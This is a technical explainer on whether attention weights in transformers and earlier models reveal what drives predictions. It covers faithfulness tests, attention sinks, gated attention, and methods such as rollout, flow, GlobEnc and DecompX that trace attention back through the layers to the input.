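An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word made the prediction more or less likely. A restaurant review might praise the "good service" but call the food "horrible garbage". If the model classifies the review as negative, a heat map of the weights could highlight both phrases in the same color, even though "good service" made that prediction less likely.

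Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the highest weight and checked how the model's confidence in its prediction changed. Removing an input that supported the prediction should lower confidence, so they counted a violation when confidence rose. The table gives the percentage of violations for raw weights and for three versions that multiply each weight by information from its gradient.

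| Score for each input | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

With raw weights, the most highlighted input worked against the prediction in roughly a third of cases. Multiplying the weights by the gradient nearly eliminated such cases on these datasets. The version in the last row is never negative, like the raw weights, but it still has far fewer violations. The gradient's size, and not only its direction, evidently helps to select inputs that support the prediction.

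### Which conclusions apply to transformers

Results from single-layer attention may not apply to transformers, which have many sets of attention weights. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* noted that the debate had so far relied largely on classification tasks and on encoder models, which read a whole text instead of predicting the next token.

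The existence of alternative weights does carry over, and for long contexts it is a mathematical certainty. Suppose a head's value vectors have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, and the head attends to 1,000 positions. A change δ in the weights leaves the head's result exactly the same if

Σ δⱼvⱼ = 0 and Σ δⱼ = 0

This is 65 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so there are at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change. All softmax weights are positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) introduced this argument and concluded that it challenges the direct interpretation of attention weights.

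The alternative weights can also look very different from the original ones. If a head spreads its weight over all 1,000 positions, Carathéodory's theorem implies that weights on at most 65 of them could produce the same output. The heat map would change from diffuse to fairly focused, but the prediction would stay the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, since the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts only alternatives that the head could compute. *On Identifiability in Transformers* instead tries to remove the ambiguity by subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the result, but the remaining weights may no longer be positive shares that sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different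 correction that keeps the weights as shares.

In transformers too, hidden states mix information from different words, because attention heads copy information between positions. Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention can also be misleading in BERT. To make their test stricter, they blocked attention between the impermissible words and the other words at every layer, so the other words couldn't carry information from the impermissible ones.

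The problem with direction may be worse in transformers. Liu and colleagues tested two transformers that answer questions about images, and most explanation methods produced more violations on them than on simpler models. In a separate experiment with LSTMs and convolutional networks, violations generally became more common as the researchers added layers.

The correlations of about 0.4 and the low rates of changed decisions come from particular LSTMs on particular tasks, so they don't carry over to transformers. Shuffling a transformer's attention weights may well change its predictions more than shuffling an LSTM's, especially when it generates text, because a language model outputs a distribution over its whole vocabulary, while a two-class classifier's output comes down to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even among the LSTMs, random shuffling changed predictions considerably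 on the CNN questions, which have the most possible answers.

Theory also hasn't settled the general question. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and cites a 2022 overview by Bibal and colleagues which concluded that the answer depends heavily on the task. It is probably safest to treat attention patterns as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) does, as a source of plausible hypotheses that researchers must then test by altering the heads.

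### Attention to an instruction that the model breaks

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) shows how a plausible hypothesis about attention can fail in a more recent language model. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France and forbid "Paris". The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases.

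Attending more to "Paris" than to "Do not" does not explain the model's failures. The forbidden word got more weight than "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. A researcher who looked only at the failures could have wrongly concluded that this attention pattern caused them.

The next table covers prompts where, without the instruction, the model would have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 0.8. Rana measured attention at the position where the answer begins and averaged it over all heads and layers.

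| | Model avoided the word | Model used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the forbidden word | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attention to the question | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Fall in the word's probability due to the instruction | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Effect of last layer's attention heads on the word's score | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Effect of last layer's feedforward network on the word's score | +9.7 | +12.4 |

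The attention weights were almost identical whether the model obeyed the instruction or broke it, but the instruction had a much larger effect when the model obeyed. Part of that difference follows from the definition of failure, since the model is unlikely to choose a word that has become very improbable. As the last two rows show, when the model broke the instruction, the last layer's heads suppressed the forbidden word less and the feedforward network promoted it more.

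To test causation, Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction, one layer at a time. On prompts where the model had followed the instruction, doing this at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average. Replacing only the output of one layer's attention heads never changed it by more than about 0.10. The last layer's residual stream therefore carried the instruction's effect, but no single layer's attention at that position accounted for most of it.

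Similar averages over the whole model could easily hide a difference in a few heads. The instruction may also have reached the answer position indirectly, through heads at earlier positions.

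## Why can a token receive much attention and contribute little?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight, so a token with a large weight and a short value vector can contribute less than one with a small weight and a long value vector. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.4, five times as long.

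The vector that matters here is the value vector after multiplication by W_O, the matrix that brings a head's result back to the size of the residual stream. Multiplying the head's sum by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each value vector by W_O and then adding. The head's output at position i is therefore

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

where b_V is a learned constant that some models add to the value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of αᵢⱼf(xⱼ) instead of by αᵢⱼ alone. They call this norm-based analysis, because "norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length.

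### Short vectors for separators and common words

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times a vector f(x) computed from the token, so a token with a large weight can contribute little if its f(x) is short. "Attention Is Not Only a Weight" measured the length of f(x) in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. In a typical head, the length varied by about 22% around its average, so for most tokens the weight probably still matters more than the length. But in one head in layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same weight could contribute 13 times as much for one token as for another.

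BERT's separator tokens tend to have shorter vectors when they receive larger attention weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the marker at the start of the input, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Separators therefore contributed little despite their large weights. Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head with nothing to add attends to a separator. The short vectors support this suggestion, which the weights alone couldn't confirm because they don't measure how much the head collects from the separator.

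BERT also discounts common words, mainly by giving them shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. When they excluded special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so rarer words also get somewhat more attention weight. Most of the discount would still not appear in a heat map of the weights.

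Researchers used attention in a German–English translation model to match each English word with its German counterpart. Matches based on contribution lengths were more accurate than those based on attention weights. The matches also depended on the layer. In one example, when the model had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", the earlier layers drew mostly on *ein*, the counterpart of "a", and the later layers on *Schüler*, the counterpart of "student".

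### What a vector's length leaves out

Suppose two tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.4, in opposite directions. The vectors sum to zero, so together the tokens have no effect, although a norm-based heat map would highlight both.

A contribution may also have no effect on later layers, because each head or neuron in them responds only to some directions in the residual stream. Even a long vector leaves the prediction unchanged if nothing responds to its direction. A short vector in the direction that separates "he" from "she" could reverse the prediction. Yu and Ha (2026) similarly argue in *Warranted Attention* that whether a contribution supports the right prediction depends on its direction, the other contributions and the part of the model that uses the sum.

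They tested this by multiplying each contribution by a learned number between 0.05 and 1 before adding them up. One task was to find the passages that support the answer to a question. The multipliers had no target values in training, but they averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for irrelevant ones. Attention had evidently collected material of little use for the task. However, the multipliers only raised the model's ranking score from 0.911 to 0.914, where 1 means that a supporting passage always comes first, so the model may already have ignored most of the irrelevant material.

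### When different weights must give the same result

Different attention weights can give a head the same output, as the previous section explained. In the three-position example from the first section, weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on the values 0.1, 3 and −1 gave 0.71. Weights of 0.265, 0.355 and 0.380 give exactly the same result, although the first position now has the smallest weight instead of the largest.

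The argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers* implies that such alternatives exist in BERT for any text of 66 or more tokens, because BERT's value vectors have 64 entries. With fewer tokens, the weights are usually unique.

If the head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the alternatives may be very close to the original weights. The other tokens' weights are already close to zero and can hardly fall, so the weights can change a lot only if the dominant token's vector is close to a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors.

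*On Identifiability in Transformers* subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and calls the remainder "effective attention". On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as the passages grew longer. In effective attention, the peaks at separators in BERT's middle layers and at punctuation in its last layers disappeared. This agrees with the norm-based results, because a token whose vector is exactly zero can have any weight without changing the output.

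Vector lengths are better than effective attention for discounting tokens that receive much attention but contribute little. In a passage of fewer than 64 tokens, there is usually nothing to subtract from raw attention, so effective attention equals raw attention even if a separator's vector is almost zero. The length of that separator's contribution is small in a passage of any size.

### Attention sinks

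Many transformers have tokens that, like BERT's separators, receive much attention and contribute little. Researchers have called them attention sinks since a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. Punctuation and words with little meaning can also become sinks, and in image models the sinks are often patches of background.

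The usual explanation is that a head must assign its attention weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If one token's value vector is near zero, the head can put nearly all its weight on that token and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

Some attention heads are active on some inputs and inactive on others. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another head, in Llama 2 7B, attends to various tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

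Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe the weight on the sink as an implicit gate. If the sink has weight a and its value vector is zero, then

result = (1 − a) × (weighted average of the other value vectors)

where the average uses the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. With a = 0.95, the head adds only 5% of what it would add without the sink. (This is the same split that makes attention entropy hard to interpret.) Fu and colleagues measured value vectors in several models with ordinary attention and found that the first token's was consistently close to zero. Setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance.

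A strong sink must have a short vector if the head's result is to be close to zero, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long one. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit. If a token has at least 1 − ε of the weight, the result is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's vector is no longer than

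(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For a sink with weight 0.95, a result of zero and other vectors of length up to 2, the limit is about 0.105.

A head could also produce zero without a sink, by spreading its weight so that the value vectors cancel. Fesser and colleagues trained a small model to return nothing for some inputs and copy the others, and the model learned to use a sink in every run. Cancellation is presumably harder to learn because it needs different weights for every text.

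### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention can't solve some tasks accurately without a sink. In one such task, a text begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must return the average of the trigger's vector and all vectors between it and the start marker, and at every other position it must return zero.

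The proof for a single layer works by contradiction:

1. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start marker and must return zero. The marker's transformed vector must therefore be close to zero.
2. Suppose that at some other position before or after the trigger, the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token z. The result there must also be zero. Other tokens can't be relied on to cancel z's contribution, because the model must also be right on short texts that don't contain them. So z's transformed vector must be close to zero too.
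3. Now take a text with only the start marker, z and the trigger. At the trigger, the model must return an average that depends on z. But z contributes almost nothing, so the model gets it wrong.

An accurate model must therefore give nearly all its attention weight to the start marker wherever it has to return zero. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a strong sink at one or more of those positions.

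The theorem depends on the weights having to sum to 1. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, so all of them can be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start marker. In experiments with small models, strong sinks developed with softmax attention but not with ReLU attention.

These theorems cover models made only of attention layers, and the task is artificial. The Gemma and Llama heads behave much like the model in the task, but this similarity doesn't prove that language models need all the sinks they have.

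### Why the first token becomes the sink

The need for a no-op doesn't explain why the sink is usually the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention head returns its value vector unchanged. Later tokens get an average of several value vectors, which has lower variance, so the first token stands out. For example, the average of ten independent vectors has a tenth of the variance of one.

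In Llama-2-7B, the feedforward network of an early layer greatly amplifies this difference. Its neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and writes a very large number into entry 2533 of the residual stream. After the next normalization step, that entry is about 260 times the average size of the others. The first token's key vector is therefore almost the same in every text, and many heads have queries that match it.

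Li and colleagues tested the first step of this explanation. The token at position 10 became a new sink when they prevented it from attending to any earlier token. It also became a sink when they scaled up the difference between its head outputs and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't have this effect, so size alone isn't the cause. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B.

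They then added a step that rescales each head's result to a standard size, and trained models with 152 million parameters. Attention to the first token fell sharply, and the loss on new text, averaged over four runs, fell from 2.78 to 2.74. This doesn't show that the difference in variance sustained the sinks, because the rescaling step also enlarges results that are close to zero, so a sink no longer helps a head contribute almost nothing. The experiment with position 10 is stronger evidence, because it created a sink in an existing model.

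### Removing heads that attend mostly to the first token

If a head with a strong sink adds almost nothing, removing it should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked the heads of four models by their average attention weight on the start marker and removed the highest-ranked ones. The table gives performance before and after removal. All results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are for a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

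| Model | Pruning ratio | Eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 → 69.4 | 10.2 → 13.6 | 71.5 → 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 → 63.1 | 7.7 → 20.6 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

The multiple-choice scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, but Llama's perplexity nearly tripled and Qwen lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K. One possible reason is that Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention on MMLU, one of the multiple-choice tests. Some heads that do nothing on those questions may be needed to work through a calculation, just as one Llama 2 head is active mainly on code.

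Removing heads by sink score lowered GSM8K accuracy much less than removing them by two standard methods based on the size of weights and activations. With the better of those two, Qwen's accuracy fell to 18.8%. The sink score helps find dispensable heads, but a high score on one kind of text doesn't show that a head is useless on others.

Fu and colleagues see heads that are rarely active as wasted capacity. When they trained models with a penalty for using some heads much more than others, average benchmark scores rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

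Removing the start marker is riskier than removing the heads that attend to it. Sok and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barbero and colleagues, in which models trained with the marker performed much worse without it. Heads that would have attended to the marker must put that weight on other tokens, and may then add unwanted information to the residual stream.

### Sinks that contribute something

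Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but contributes little, so their definition excludes useful sinks. Fesser and colleagues call any token a sink if it gets most of the weight from many positions. They find that some of these sinks have short value vectors and serve as no-ops. Others have value vectors of ordinary length, so a head that attends to them adds nearly the same vector at many positions. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting.

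Researchers studied no-op and broadcast sinks in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The two kinds of sink have similar attention patterns, so the researchers distinguished them by the length of the sink's value vector and the similarity of the vectors that the head adds at different positions. In the image model DINOv2-G, no-op sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcast sinks were concentrated in the deeper layers.

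Changing the value vectors confirmed the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final vectors only slightly, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector changed them a lot. Setting a broadcast sink's value vector to zero also changed them a lot.

However, replacing a broadcast sink's vector with a sink vector from another image had a much smaller effect. The sink seems to add roughly the same vector whatever the image shows. A token can therefore have a large attention weight, a long vector and a clear effect on the model, yet provide little information about the particular input. Researchers could not detect this from the attention weight or the length of the contribution.

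These experiments don't establish how common broadcast sinks are in language models, where later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks in language models can receive a lot of attention and often hold information gathered from the words before them, so researchers shouldn't assume that such a token is a no-op just because it looks unimportant.

### How gated attention removes sinks

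If a head uses a sink to do nothing, giving it a direct way to do nothing should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's result by a gate:

gated result = result × σ(xᵢW_θ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at the current position, W_θ is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate can be a single number for the whole head or a separate number for each entry of the head's output. If the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

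They compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters. The table includes the size of the largest entry in the internal vectors (the largest activation), averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the result, one number per entry | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
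| On the result, one number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| On the result, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the result, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the result, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can switch off a single head at a particular position. A gate shared across heads can't switch off one head alone, a fixed gate can't respond to the text, and a gate that stays above 0.5 can't switch anything off. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that supplies the information, so it can't respond to the position receiving it. This pattern is strong evidence that heads use sinks mainly as no-ops.

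*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports similar results. Gates that depended on the current internal vector eliminated sinks, but fixed gates and gates that depended only on the token or its position did not.

In Li and colleagues' explanation, extreme activations produce the sink. The gate on value vectors reduced the largest activation by 88%, to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require extreme activations. But 125 may still be large compared with the other entries, so the result doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' explanation for ordinary models.

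According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026), the gate reduces both the sink's effect on the output and the gradients that reach the sink's value vector during training.

Removing sinks seems to matter most for contexts longer than those in training. At 32,000 tokens, the longest context in training, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, and their ungated model scored 79.5. After they stretched the models' position codes to cover longer texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence stops at 128,000 tokens.

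### Are gated attention weights easier to read?

Without a sink, a heat map has no bright column at the first token, so differences between other tokens are easier to see, but the weights can be more misleading. Suppose an ordinary head gives 0.90 of its weight to a first token with a value of zero, 0.08 to "Tomas" and 0.02 to a comma. A gated head could give 0.80 to "Tomas" and 0.20 to the comma, then multiply the result by a gate of 0.1. If the value vectors are the same, both heads add the same vector to the residual stream. But the first heat map shows a nearly inactive head, while the second seems to show strong reliance on "Tomas".

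Low gate values are normal. They averaged 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' best version. Anyone interpreting a gated model's attention weights should therefore multiply them by the gate. If the gate has a separate value for each vector entry, the calculation must also include the value vectors, because the gate can change their direction as well as their length.

OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a different design that avoids this problem. Each head has a learned number s, which adds an extra term to the softmax:

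αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ) + exp(s))

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) says the extra term in the softmax denominator serves the same purpose as a sink, which is to make up for a head's inability to abstain. The term has no value vector, so the weight it takes contributes nothing to the head's output. If the term has a score of s = 4 and three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the tokens get weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, instead of the 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 they would get without the term. The weights on real tokens sum to only 0.17, which shows directly that the head is mostly inactive.

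Neither design makes attention weights a complete measure of contribution. The value vectors still differ in length and direction, and in a long text different weights can produce the same result. A gate on the head's result multiplies every token's contribution by the same numbers, so it can't separate useful tokens from useless ones, as Yu and Ha point out.

Sinks can also persist or change function. Fu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 still gives the first token substantial attention despite having the extra softmax term. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. To find hidden no-op sinks, Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens with a large attention weight and a short value vector.

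## Can attention be traced back through the layers to the input?

Above the first layer, a position holds information from other tokens as well as its own. To find out which input words a later layer is attending to, researchers have to trace its attention weights back through the layers below.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* estimated how quickly BERT mixes information from different tokens, using 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens. It used gradients to measure how strongly each internal vector responds to small changes in each input token, then converted each vector's results into shares that sum to 1. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had the largest share.

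The vectors still keep a recognisable trace of their own tokens. A learned linear map identified the right token for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. But the map only had to choose among the tokens of the same input, and the right token's share of 10.7% is about seven times the average share of the others. A heat map can therefore label a position in a late layer with its word, but the attention weight on that position can't be read as the weight on that word, because the vector there also mixes in other tokens.

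### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention in later layers back to the input tokens. Both start from a graph with one node for each position in each layer. The connections between neighbouring layers are weighted by attention, averaged over heads.

The graph also needs the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. If W is a layer's attention matrix and V holds the vectors at all positions, the layer computes roughly

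V + WV = (I + W)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of I + W sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2:

A = ½W + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first, which gives A_L … A₂A₁ for a model with L layers. Each entry of the product sums the weights of all paths from one input token to one final position, where a path's weight is the product of the matrix entries along it.

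Take a model with two tokens and two layers, in which the first token attends only to itself. The second token gives the first a raw weight of 0.6 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two. Averaging with the identity halves these weights to 0.3 and 0.1, and raises the second token's weight on itself to 0.7 and 0.9. Information from the first input can reach the second token's final state by two paths:

moves across in layer one, then stays: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
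stays in layer one, then moves across: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10

Rollout gives an influence of 0.37. The last layer's raw weight is only 0.2 because it omits what the second position had already received in layer one. Without the residual connection, the product would be 0.68.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's influence is the largest amount that could flow between its input node and the final position. A path can carry no more than its narrowest connection allows, so in the example the first path carries 0.3 and the second 0.1. They share no connection, so the total is 0.4. Where paths overlap, they share capacity, so their separate maximums can't be added. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the division of capacity that gives the largest total flow.

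The second input's influence on the same final state is 0.63 by rollout and 0.70 by flow. The rollout values sum to 1, while the flow values sum to 1.10 because flow computes the maximum for each input separately. Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by 16.

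### Tests on two classifiers

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small 6-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. They replaced each token with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these ablation scores with attention from the position the classifier reads. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences, and correlations with gradients.

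| Measure | Ablation, layer 1 | Ablation, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In this model's final layer, rollout and flow agree with ablation far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still represents its own token, agrees with ablation almost as well as rollout through all six layers.

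The results were much worse for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a sentiment task. In the final layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This test used only 100 sentences. The same comparison gave 0.46 to 0.61 on the agreement task, so using gradients as the standard can't fully explain the low correlations. Sentiment often depends on how several words combine, which may make it harder to trace through attention weights alone.

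### The drift toward early tokens

In both of these models, tokens could attend to earlier and later tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased toward early tokens in models with a causal mask, and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that when the calculation leaves out the residual connection, every position's total attention converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay within fixed bounds. The first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves. Every other position passes some weight to it in each layer, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Restricting each position to a window of recent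 tokens slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

Averaging with the identity doesn't solve the problem either. Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2 small gives 57% of its attention to the first token. If every later position gave the first token that share in each of the 12 layers, rollout would attribute at least 98% of the final state to it. Much of that weight probably falls on a value vector close to zero, but rollout ignores the size of value vectors.

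The influence that researchers measure in real models doesn't collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the equal split between attention and the residual connection. They replace it with a share λ for each layer:

A = (1 − λ)I + λW
λ = (‖new‖ + ‖attention‖ − ‖old‖) / (2‖new‖)

Here ‖old‖ and ‖new‖ are the lengths of the residual stream vector before and after the attention step, and ‖attention‖ is the length of the vector the heads add. Suppose the old vector has length 10 and the heads add a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it. The new length is 10.2 and λ is 0.11. If λ is 0.11 in both layers, the first token's influence in the two-token example falls from 0.37 to 0.09.

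They tested ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using gradients to measure how much each position influenced the predicted next token. In most of their comparisons, this influence was greatest at the beginning and end of the text. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured distributions of influence, on a scale where 1 means all the influence would have to move from one end of the text to the other for the two to match.

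| Residual connection in the calculation | Distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.62 |
| Fixed at one half | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

This is strong evidence that a fixed half is wrong for these models, but it doesn't show that the corrected rollout can find the important words in a particular text. The profiles are averages by position over many texts, and for half of the models the researchers removed the words' effect on attention altogether. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects more generally that rollout, like other attention-based methods, measures only routing, not influence.

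### Adding value vectors, residuals and normalisation

A better trace has to include what the heads actually move. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, build each layer's matrix from vectors instead of weights, in these steps:

1. For each pair of positions, multiply the attention weight by the transformed value vector, as in the norm-based analysis of single heads, and add the results for all heads.
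2. Add the position's old vector to its contribution to itself. This replaces the fixed half with the actual residual connection.
3. Apply layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by learned numbers. Each contribution loses its own mean, but all of them share the standard deviation of the complete vector, so they still add up correctly apart from a learned constant.
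4. Skip the feedforward network, keep the residual connection around it, and apply the second layer normalization.
5. Take the length of each resulting vector, and multiply the matrices of lengths as in rollout.

The next table shows how adding these components changed the rank correlation with a gradient-based score in BERT models trained to classify sentiment, the logical relation between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech.

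| Matrix used in rollout | Sentiment | MNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed half residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, fixed half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

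Rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it (second row) ranks the words of the sentiment task worse than chance. Most of the improvement comes from the value vectors and the actual residual connection.

In the sixth row, including one more real component of the layer ruins the result, so a more complete account of a layer isn't always more accurate. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalization steps have a few very large learned weights that tend to counteract each other, and they suspect that the second step largely cancels the distortion from the first. If so, a calculation that stops between the two steps describes vectors that the model is about to rescale.

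GlobEnc leaves out the feedforward network's direct effect and the final classifier. It also discards the direction of each contribution before combining layers, so if a word's contributions along two paths cancel, rollout still adds their lengths.

### Carrying whole vectors through the network

DecompX, a later method by largely the same team, avoids this by keeping the vectors until the end. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the vector at each position i as a sum with one part for every input token k:

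xᵢ = xᵢ←₁ + xᵢ←₂ + … + xᵢ←ₙ

At the start, the only nonzero part at each position is the one for its own token. The method then passes every part through the same operations as the complete vector. Attention mixes the parts from different positions using the model's actual weights, the residual connection adds old parts to new ones, and normalization works as in GlobEnc.

Layers add learned constants, called biases, that belong to no input token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens, giving a larger share to tokens whose part of the representation has a larger absolute dot product with the bias. This division is a convention, since other divisions would also make the parts add up to the full representation.

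The feedforward network is harder to decompose because its activation function f is nonlinear, so f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b). At each neuron, DecompX replaces f with a straight line through the origin and the point (x, f(x)), where x is the neuron's total input. Each part of the input is then multiplied by f(x)/x. The results add up to exactly f(x), but the share assigned to each part can be misleading.

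For example, suppose a neuron returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. "Good" contributes +2 and "not" contributes −3, so the total is −1 and the output is 0. The slope is also 0, so neither word gets credit, even though the output would have been 2 without "not".

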